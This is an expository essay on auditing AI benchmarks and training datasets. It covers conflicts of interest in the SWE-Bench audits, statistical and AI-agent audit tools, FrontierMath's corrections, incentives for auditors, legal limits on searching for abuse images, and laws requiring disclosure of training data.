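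Researchers are even less consistent. *TestJack* (October 2026) still calls SWE-bench Verified the de facto standard, and the SWE-bench team presents it on its website as a reliable test. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 60 from SWE-Bench Pro. *ContextWeaver* (2026) already uses the corrected 642-task release, while *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses its own 618-task set, which leaves out the tasks that auditors had shown to be faulty.

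### An auditor with its own models on the leaderboard

OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, so its February audit was partly a check of its own work. It was an outside auditor of SWE-Bench Pro, but it had a stake in the results of both audits because its models compete on both benchmarks.

The choice of tasks can favour the auditor even if every verdict is right. In February OpenAI examined tasks that its model had failed. This approach mostly finds faults that lowered the model's scores and misses tasks that the model passed because the tests were weak. The July audit was more balanced because it also looked for weak tests.

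OpenAI also had reason to dislike SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that its coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored only 31 points on it in Artificial Analysis' ranking, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's retraction came about three weeks later, the same week it released its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

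Scale AI has competing interests too. Meta, a rival of OpenAI, bought 49% of the company in 2025, and Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI was already ending its work with Scale. By October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale's standardised leaderboards for SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve had audited SWE-Bench Pro in May and found about a third of the pass and fail verdicts it reviewed to be wrong. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark at the time.

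Even so, OpenAI's main finding is well supported. The LessWrong audit had found similar faults months earlier, and Scale AI, which had an interest in defending its benchmark, later repaired or discarded far more tasks than OpenAI had called broken.

OpenAI's verdicts on individual tasks are harder to check. The 618-task version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves out only tasks for which someone had published task-specific evidence. It excludes 112 because of an independent public audit and one because of OpenAI's. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI published its reviewers' ratings for every SWE-bench task they examined, so anyone could see which tasks it had rejected and dispute those decisions.

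## Audits of many benchmarks at once by statistics and AI, 2025–2026

Most benchmark audits cover one benchmark at a time because experts have to read the tasks, which can take hundreds of hours. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed two less laborious ways to decide which tasks a person should read. One is to look for odd patterns in which models get which questions right, and the other is to have an AI model inspect each task.

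### Questions that strong models fail and weak models pass

Researchers usually report a model's average score and treat it as a summary of the model's ability. Truong and colleagues, at Stanford University, worked out what follows if that is true. If the average captures everything the answers reveal about ability, and answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

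P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

The formula has the same form as the one for preference pairs, with the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty z replacing the two scores. Under this formula, greater ability raises the chance of a correct answer on every question, so a question on which stronger models tend to do worse is worth checking, as in Land and Bikel's audit of preference benchmarks.

Suppose that five models answer five questions, with 1 for an answer marked correct and 0 for one marked wrong:

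| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with total | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.72 | |

Question 5 has a negative correlation with the total, so the method flags it. Its answer key may be wrong, and models D and E may have made the same mistake as the key. Or the question may be sound and test a skill that the models that are stronger overall lack. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that real benchmarks often measure more than one ability, in which case a sound question can have a negative correlation.

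The method can't detect a fault that affects every model equally. If the answer key is wrong and all the models give the right answer, they all score zero on that question, so there is no pattern to find. This will happen more often as models improve. The method also needs results from many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

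### What reviewers found in nine benchmarks

The team used models' results from HELM, a public leaderboard, to flag the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. They picked these questions by their average correlation with all the others, a measure closely related to the one in the table above.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 997 | 90 | Psychologist specialising in mathematics tests |
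| MMLU high school mathematics | 271 | 79 | The same psychologist |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 998 | 91 | Two medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 79 | The same two |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 79 | The same two |
| ThaiExam (Thai school and finance exams) | 560 | 40 | Native Thai speaker |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety rules) | 5,693 | 41 | One of the benchmark's makers |
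| OpenBookQA (everyday science) | 500 | 91 | Checked against public sources |
| Five other MMLU subjects | 565 | 79 | Checked against public sources |

The method did best on a benchmark where 42 of the 50 questions it flagged (84%) were faulty. Stanford HAI's news item *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but that figure is the highest of the nine results.

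ThaiExam shows why the reviewer's background matters. One question asks what a doctor should do when the national anthem starts playing while a badly injured patient waits in the emergency room. The official answer is to run back by a route where nobody can see. In another question, text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, so the correct answer was missing from the options.

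The paper understates the share of invalid questions in GSM8K, putting it at about 5%. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes this share as "a total of 88 questions" and gives the size of the test set as 997, which makes the share 8.8%. The 5% probably comes from the introduction to the study by Vendrow and colleagues, which understated the study's own result in the same way. The psychologist then found 16 faulty questions that the earlier study had missed, bringing the total to 104, or just over 10%. The news item wrongly gives 5% as the share of all benchmarks that are invalid.

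The paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after the revision. Removing 88 of 997 questions can raise a model's score by at most 8.8 percentage points, so this change in rank is possible only if the models' scores were close together or the revision also fixed the way HELM graded the answers.

HELM's grading was poor. It took the last number in a response as the answer and compared it with the key character by character, so it marked "$7" right and "$7.00" wrong. Human reviewers found faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions. Of these, 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the same questions and identified invalid ones with 98% precision. Developers can avoid most of these faults by using better grading software, without changing the benchmark.

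Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford group, told the university's news service that benchmark developers' reactions were "mixed". Most agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but they were often reluctant to commit to maintaining their benchmarks continuously.

### An AI agent that inspects each task

Wang and colleagues released Auto Benchmark Audit in May 2026. It reads the tasks themselves, so it can audit a benchmark that no model has taken. One AI agent downloads the benchmark and puts each task's instructions, files, tests and reference answer into a standard format. A second agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, checks these for faults.

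The second agent has to imagine giving only the instructions to five experienced developers and ask whether most of them could reliably write a solution that passes the tests. A fault is minor if a competent developer could work out what the tests require with some effort, and major if no amount of expertise would help. The agent does not flag tasks that are clear but very difficult. For every flag, it names the file containing the evidence and suggests a repair.

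The team applied the tool to benchmarks from the release reports of five leading models and from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. They usually audited 100 to 500 tasks from each benchmark, or all of them if there were fewer.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
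| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Search and retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% |

Another 15.1% of the tasks had only minor flags. Mathematics benchmarks did best, probably because most of their tasks have a single numerical answer and need no special software. In safety benchmarks, about half of the flagged faults concerned the scoring, which often relies on another AI model's judgement or on an incomplete list of criteria.

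Seven of the 22 safety benchmarks account for about three-quarters of the safety tasks with major flags. The rate in the other 15 is only about 20%, so the overall 42.2% is not typical of safety benchmarks. The tool flagged 197 of 200 tasks in one benchmark, BenchmarkCards, and 115 of 116 in another, PrefCleanBench. When nearly every task is flagged, the most likely cause is either one fault that all the tasks share or a dataset that doesn't fit the tool's definition of a task, rather than many separate mistakes.

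### How far to trust the 25.7%

People checked 56 of the tool's 14,024 major findings and judged 41 (73%) correct and another ten partly correct. Multiplying 25.7% by 0.73, which gives about 19%, is not a valid way to estimate the share of broken tasks.

The 73% is a share of findings, while the 25.7% is a share of tasks. Flagged tasks average 1.6 major findings, and one correct finding is enough to make a task faulty. If a task has two findings, each with an independent 73% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 93%. The 56 findings came from only 12 well-known benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of the tool's precision on the other 156, including those where it flagged almost everything. With a sample of 56, the true precision for those 12 could be from about 60% to 85%.

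Multiplying by the precision also ignores the faults that the tool missed. Its recall against the Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers' fixes was 66.7%, and dividing the 19% by that would bring the estimate back up to 28%. But that test was easier than the main audit, because the tool could also read records of models attempting the tasks. In the main audit it read only the task files, and it gave major flags to just five of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks. The team audited eight benchmarks both ways, and with the files alone the tool identified an average of 53% of the tasks that got a major flag when it also had the records.

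On SWE-Bench Pro, the tool gave major flags to 85 of the 731 public tasks (12%), while OpenAI's two reviews had judged 27% and 34% broken. Adding the 142 tasks with only minor flags raises the tool's share to 31%, though these may not be the same tasks that OpenAI rejected. The tool's figure for coding is therefore probably too low, and its figure for safety may be too high. The 25.7% is best read as a sign that faults are common, and the individual flags are more useful than the total.

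Wang and colleagues also report that average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 rose by almost 10% when they left out the flagged tasks. Some increase would be likely even if many of the flags were wrong, because leaving out tasks that models often fail raises the average.

### BenchGuard and the cost of reading the results

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe BenchGuard, a simpler tool that appeared that April. It puts a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment into a single prompt and asks a model to find contradictions between them. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming problems, the instructions ask for a list of drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES. But the scoring program looks for the ordinary name "Foscarnet", so a model that follows the instructions fails.

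Nine subject experts had helped to review ScienceAgentBench, but its makers confirmed 12 faults that BenchGuard's developers reported. Those 12 can't show how many faults the tool misses, because the audit itself produced the list. A set of 50 biology tasks from BIXBench provides a better test. Experts had already revised 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 separate problems. The best of five AI models identified 13 of the 24 exactly, and the five together identified 20. (The revised set came from Phylo, a company where some of BenchGuard's developers work, but the experts did not use the tool.)

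All five models also flagged a fault that the experts had missed. One task is to find all the genes that differ significantly between two groups, but the reference solution first discards two of the samples, which the person attempting the task isn't told. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know why a step makes sense tend to forget that others haven't been told about it.

Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. They produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or trivial. The researchers took less than an hour to go through the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions, and reduced them to five groups of probable faults. Human review therefore still takes the most effort, though much less than having experts read every task from scratch.

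Wang and colleagues ran their own tool on the same tasks, using the model that had done best with BenchGuard. The tool found 15 of the 24 problems in BIXBench, two more than BenchGuard, and matched BenchGuard's count in ScienceAgentBench. A two-problem difference is too small to show that an agent that explores the files works better than a single long prompt.

### FrontierMath's second version

These tools need access to the tasks and their answers. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is mostly private so that developers can't easily train on it. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, did its own audit.

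Mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about one problem in 20. In a later article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious, though it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

Both figures were far too low. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked them, and on 12 June Epoch released a second version. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), this version corrected 135 problems and removed 12. That is 147 of the original 350, or 42%, more than eight times the first estimate.

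Epoch has described the errors as "small but critical". The gap probably exists because a reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily accept the same mistake, while a model that solves the problem from scratch gets a different answer. Until recently, models could not solve enough of these problems to help find such errors.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the corrections and that the ranking stayed similar. Correcting wrong answer keys would have this effect if the errors had lowered all the models' scores at a similar rate. The size of the rise is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI services, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The post attributes most of that rise to the corrections.

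That would require an almost perfect result on the faulty problems. A score of 35% on the 48 private Tier 4 problems is 17 correct answers. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. The reported score is slightly higher, so the two tests probably differed in other ways, such as the settings or random variation between runs.

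### What outsiders could not check

Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public. In a LessWrong post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader pointed out that one of the first problems Epoch published had a formula that made no sense. The problem's author thanked him, and Epoch fixed it. Outsiders couldn't check the private problems for errors in this way, and they can't tell whether the 135 corrections are right or how serious each error was.

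OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, is the exception. It has access to all the private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It also has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. So the only outside organisation able to check most of the answers was a developer whose own models take the test. Epoch withholds the remaining problems and solutions to see whether OpenAI's models do better on material the company has seen. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on that material in Tiers 1–3 and worse in Tier 4, but neither difference was statistically significant.

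Outsiders can read the questions in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, but not the answers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, mostly from Yale University, had physicists work out their own answers to 56 of the 70 questions. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these answers before anyone changed a question. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for the same model on all 70.

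The 14 missing questions can't explain the gap, since the model would still have scored 66% overall if it had failed all of them. The cause must be the answers, the grading or the test conditions. Ansari and colleagues suspect the grading. On another physics benchmark, PHYBench, the grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, an equivalent expression. But Ansari and colleagues could not compare their answers with the official ones, and Artificial Analysis does not publish its grade for each question. If the physicists made some of the same mistakes as the model, the new score is too high.

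The team also audited five other physics benchmarks. For four of them, it checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, these checks would therefore mostly find faults that had lowered the model's scores. Removing the faulty questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam left 116 of 202 questions and raised the model's score from 47% to 79%.

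### When the auditor and the model make the same mistake

An AI auditor often checks an answer key by solving the questions, which is risky if it makes the same mistakes as the models being tested. Suppose that on 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions the key is right, but the auditor and a tested model give the same wrong answer. If the auditor reports those 30 answers in the key as errors and the maintainer accepts its corrections, the model's score rises by three percentage points, while a better model that had answered those questions correctly loses three. The auditor will also miss an error in the key if it makes the same error when solving the question.

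The statistical method has a similar weakness. If the strong models share an error that the weak ones don't make, the method will flag a sound question that exposes the error as suspicious.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option, and that this is more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. So the models best able to audit a difficult benchmark are also the most likely to share the errors of the leading models it tests.

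BenchGuard's results suggest that using several models helps, but less than it would if their misses were independent. Its five models individually missed 46% to 67% of the 24 known problems in BIXBench. With independent misses, only about one problem would have gone undetected by all five, but four did. Some of that overlap may be because those four were harder to find.

Different types of AI judge can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, on marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, as measured against human ratings. The study could not determine whether the cause was similar training, unclear criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

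The danger is smaller when a person can verify a finding without trusting the model's reasoning. Anyone can confirm that a scoring program looks for "Foscarnet" when the instructions ask for SMILES, or run a program to check for a missing file. But checking a disputed answer in advanced mathematics or medicine requires an expert to solve the problem, preferably before seeing what the AI proposes.

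## Who does the auditing, and what money, careers and law do to it

Hardly anyone has the job of checking public datasets. Most auditors do it alongside other work, and their reasons for looking affect what they find.

### What different auditors look for

University researchers need results that a conference will publish, which draws them to famous datasets. At least five teams have re-examined the labels in ImageNet's validation set. Many other teams use a dataset without checking it, as happened with NudeNet. A paper describes a dataset at one moment, and few academics return a year later to see what the maintainers fixed, probably because a second paper about the same faults is hard to publish.

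Other auditors depend on child protection bodies to confirm suspected abuse images. These bodies mostly search for images already on record, and the Canadian centre examined NudeNet only after a tip. Some campaign groups search on behalf of particular people. Rights Alliance looked for its members' books in Books3, and Human Rights Watch looked for children's photographs in LAION-5B. These searches produce a list of items to remove, but seldom an estimate of how many similar items remain.

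Journalists prefer faults that readers can recognise, ideally ones tied to a name. The Atlantic's database, for example, let authors search for themselves in Books3. Press coverage also gets fast responses, and Microsoft and MIT each withdrew a dataset within days of it. But journalists rarely report what share of a dataset is affected.

A company that sells data or auditing tools benefits when faults are common and its product can detect them. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked passwords, found them in its audit. FutureHouse, whose agents search scientific literature, found exam answers that the literature contradicts. Such findings can be true and still leave out any faults the company's product can't detect.

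Developers whose models compete on a benchmark can afford more engineers and computing power than most academics can. Their strongest incentive is to look for faults that lower their own scores, as OpenAI's choice of tasks for its audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests.

Some useful reports came from people acting alone, including Mark Russo, who reported NudeNet, and a reader who noticed a meaningless formula in FrontierMath. Such people find faults by accident and have nobody to defend them if something goes wrong, as when Google locked Russo out of his email.

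An auditor's conflict of interest is a good reason to check the findings. Checking is easiest when the auditor publishes every disputed item, as Northcutt's team did with its gallery of label errors. A finding also becomes more credible when the audited organization accepts it against its own interest, as Scale AI did when it repaired its benchmark.

### Credit for corrections

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One called data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". Another, who had worked with medical images, said no university or company wants to spend millions more each year maintaining a finished dataset.

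The curators also could not tell who was using their data. They could count citations, but many papers cite a dataset for its ideas without using the data, and a company that downloads it may publish nothing. A maintainer who finds an error therefore has no list of users to warn.

The interviews don't show how common these problems are. The team recruited people who already cared about fairness, most of them from North America and Europe. Sony, which employs several of the researchers, paid for the study. But Longjohn and colleagues, drawing on their experience running a dataset repository, also describe a field that undervalues data work. They cite a survey of more than 100 papers introducing image datasets, 37% of which did not describe the labellers at all. Only five of 100 papers on datasets with human subjects mentioned an ethics review.

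The NeurIPS conference created a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, partly to give such work a respectable venue. Its calls for papers have invited audits of existing datasets as well as new datasets, so researchers can earn credit for exposing faults. The study of hateful captions in LAION's collections appeared in this track. In 2025 the track also began to require that authors put their data in a public repository and describe it in Croissant, a machine-readable format. These rules apply at submission, and the organisers have little control over a dataset after they accept the paper.

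Researchers get less credit for repairing a fault than for exposing it. Someone who sends corrections to a dataset's maintainer gets a thank-you at best, while someone who releases a corrected copy under a new name gets a paper, citations and a dataset of their own. MMLU-Redux, ReImageNet and HLE-Verified were all released this way. This incentive probably helps explain why so many repairs are made outside the original dataset, although the wish to keep old scores comparable also matters.

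Longjohn and colleagues suggest that repositories could make original datasets easier to correct. Each dataset would have a permanent, citable identifier, a named contact who answers questions, and a new version number whenever a file changes. A repository could then list the people who supplied corrections as contributors to the new version, which they could put on a CV. Zhao and colleagues want funders to pay for maintenance and to count a long-term maintenance plan as a research contribution.

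### Paying people to find errors

*Humanity's Last Exam* is the clearest example of a benchmark whose maintainers paid outsiders to report errors. Even after the bounty, experts who checked the benchmark disputed many of its answers.

The prizes for difficult questions had already made wrong answer keys more likely. A bounty per error also favors mistakes that are quick to spot, whereas the worst ones in this exam may take a specialist hours to confirm, and the specialist earns nothing if the key turns out to be right.

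Finding suspicious items now takes little work, but confirming and fixing the faults still takes many hours of skilled work. A maintainer with a small budget would probably do better to pay a few experts for their time, whether or not they find anything, than to pay strangers for each mistake they find.

### The ban on holding abuse images

The law restricts auditors most when they look for the most serious fault, child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Knowingly possessing CSAM is a crime under US federal law, with no exception for research. A narrow defence covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. An auditor who downloaded the images behind LAION-5B's confirmed CSAM links would have had about a thousand, too many for that defence.

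In England, a person accused of possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason. But the courts treat deliberately downloading an image as making a copy of it, a separate and more serious offence to which that defence does not apply.

The UK has since moved towards an exception for people who test AI models. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce child abuse images, or faced serious legal risk if they tried, so they could not find out when their safeguards failed. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for testers it authorises, set conditions on the authorisation, charge fees and make breaching the conditions an offence. The testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's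 announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives the power to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve.

It may also do little for someone who audits a dataset. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or can be used to create it, and a training dataset does not create anything. The definition also covers activities "in connection with" such a test, so an authorised tester might be able to examine a model's training images while testing the model. Someone checking a public photograph collection without a particular model in mind would have a much weaker argument for being covered.

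Section 72 of the Act, which is not yet in force, may cause researchers new difficulties. It creates an offence of possessing an AI model made or adapted for producing abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. There is a defence for people investigating or preventing crime, but the person charged has to prove it, and a researcher would need to be confident that a court would accept an academic study as that kind of work.

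Researchers at Stanford have asked the US Congress for a safe harbour, meaning a legal promise not to prosecute, for companies that test their own models for CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* sets out the proposal, which the policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn has promoted. A safe harbour would help only companies that want to test. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a commentary on her argument, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, cares much about making its model safer.

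This proposal is also about what models produce, whereas dataset auditors mainly need a lawful way to have suspect links checked. David Thiel managed this under existing law when he audited LAION-5B, but he needed Microsoft's matching service and the cooperation of child protection bodies in two countries, which a lone researcher would struggle to arrange.

### The risks of downloading everything else

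Auditors can also get into legal trouble over lawful images, because downloading a sample from a link index means copying other people's photographs, many of them copyrighted and some private. In 2024 a German court relied on a copyright exception for scientific research to dismiss a photographer's claim against LAION, which had downloaded his picture to compare it with its caption. A university auditor in Europe could probably use the same exception, but a company that sells auditing tools would have more difficulty doing so.

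Several curators told Zhao and colleagues that they worried about breaking laws they did not fully understand, and one had consulted a copyright lawyer. Some stored only web addresses to avoid copying pictures. This protects the curator but passes the legal risk to everyone who downloads the pictures, including auditors.

Websites can also sue. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued two nonprofits over the scraping of posts for a study of online hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company's attempt to revive its claims. One questioned its claim for damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. But even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend, and a researcher without a university's lawyers may choose another subject.

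US law also gives more protection to people who look for security flaws than to those who look for other faults. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, copyright law probably still forbids researchers to break encryption or copy protection for purposes other than security. Auditors of public datasets seldom need to do that. But some links that were open when a dataset was built now lead to a login page, and bypassing that page to see what a model was trained on would be legally risky.

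*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The proposal is about testing companies' models, so it would not have covered Russo, but he needed something similar, a way to tell Google what he was doing and reach a person who could judge whether he was telling the truth.

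It is hard to say how often legal fears stop research, because people rarely publish accounts of studies they didn't do. Researchers writing in Lawfare describe most of what the field knew about the subject as "folklore". They gathered the experiences of dozens of computer scientists in the US and the UK to provide better evidence.

### What happened to the Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which found the abuse images in LAION-5B, shrank soon afterwards. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, left the post in late 2023. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the Observatory, and that it had let some contracts lapse and told other staff to look for new jobs. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory and said the work on child safety would continue under new leadership.

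People disagree about the cause. The Observatory had also studied false rumours about US elections, and Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor Americans. They demanded its documents, conservative groups sued, and the university spent millions of dollars on lawyers. Many researchers concluded that Stanford had given in to political pressure. The university pointed out that the Observatory's founding grants were running out, though it also said that lawsuits and congressional investigations were having a chilling effect on research.

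Both explanations may be right, since a group under investigation will find it harder to raise money. Neither involved datasets, but when the Observatory lost much of its staff over its election research, the capacity to audit image collections shrank too. Some of the expertise stayed at Stanford, where Pfefferkorn, who had worked at the Observatory, joined the institute for human-centred AI.

### What developers now have to disclose

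Two laws require developers to publish something about their training data. California's, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics a developer must cover in a "high-level summary", including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data is copyrighted or personal, and whether the developer cleaned it. Developers may give estimates for datasets that keep changing. The law covers systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones. It sets no penalties, but the state could sue under its general law against unfair competition.

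xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also says that the law is too vague and violates its right to free speech by forcing it to describe how it builds its product. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product, like many other disclosures the law requires of businesses, and that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to reveal.

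In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). An appeal court heard arguments on 18 November, and one of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

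The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including an open model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training data. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and describe how they tried to remove illegal content. For data they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

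Neither kind of summary would help an auditor much. The table shows what is needed to find some of the faults that auditors have reported in public datasets.

| Fault | What an auditor needs | In a California summary | In an EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | The image files or their fingerprints | No | No |
| Text in the wrong language | A sample of the text | No | No |
| Benchmark answers in the training data | A searchable copy of the text | No | No |
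| A pirated book collection | The collection's name | Only if the developer names it as a source | Yes, if it is a large public dataset |
| Pages from a particular website | A list of domains | Only if the developer names it as a source | Only if it is among the top 10% |

The EU's list leaves out most websites. A developer who scraped 40 million domains would name four million of them, and a personal blog or a small clinic's website would probably be among the other 36 million. OpenAI's Californian summary is much vaguer. Popular AI reports that it groups the data for all the company's systems under broad headings such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. Readers can't tell from that description whether the data contains any passports, or how many.

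A summary is most useful when it names a public dataset, because auditors can then examine that dataset directly. Meta's mention of Books3 was useful for this reason. Regulators and courts can also check a summary's claims. If a developer says it removed illegal content and later evidence shows it didn't, the false statement may itself be an offence. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on the institute's brief in support of disclosure, argues that large companies control what the public learns about these systems and transparency laws can loosen that control.

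### Whether openness is punished

Many people who publish datasets believe they are penalised for it. Outsiders can inspect an open dataset and find its faults, newspapers report them, and the maintainer has to apologise, fix the dataset or withdraw it. A company that trains on a similar crawl and publishes nothing avoids all of this, even if its data is worse, so a sensible developer would conclude that it is safer not to disclose. LAION had to clean up its dataset in public after Thiel's report, while outsiders could not look for abuse images in the data behind OpenAI's or Google's image generators.

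Meta may have drawn that conclusion. Authors sued Meta within months of its disclosure about Books3, and its July 2023 paper on Llama 2 described the data only as coming from publicly available sources. The timing fits, but competition could also explain the change, since most of Meta's rivals had already stopped describing their data.

Keeping training data private protects developers less than the argument suggests. Anthropic never published its collection of pirated books and still had to settle with authors, and authors suing Nvidia are using the company's internal documents. Courts can make companies hand over material that auditors can't get, but only for someone with a legal claim and the money to pursue it. Open publishing has also continued, with LAION and EleutherAI both releasing new datasets after the trouble with their old ones.

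Secrecy also hurts those who rely on it, as when errors in FrontierMath went undetected for a long time. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 image generators released between 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. They could not tell whether the training data was responsible, partly because developers keep it private.

One reply is to leave open datasets open and let inspectors examine the closed ones. Thiel has called for audits of companies' private training data, and for some faults this would be fairly simple. A company could run hash matching on its own computers, much as LAION did, and would need to share only the matches. To look for personal documents or abusive captions, inspectors would have to read samples, but they could do so on the company's premises. There is a precedent for this kind of access. In 2024, OpenAI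 agreed to let lawyers for authors suing it over copyright examine training data on a secured computer without an internet connection.

xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. Confidential inspection would answer most of that objection, since the rivals would never see the account. But the public would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing the evidence, which is the weakness of OpenAI's unpublished verdicts on individual SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Inspectors whom the company chooses and pays would have a reason to be lenient. European regulators can already demand more detailed documentation about training data than the public summary contains, so they could do some of this work themselves. Academics, journalists and charities, who found most of the harmful material in public training data, have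 no such right.
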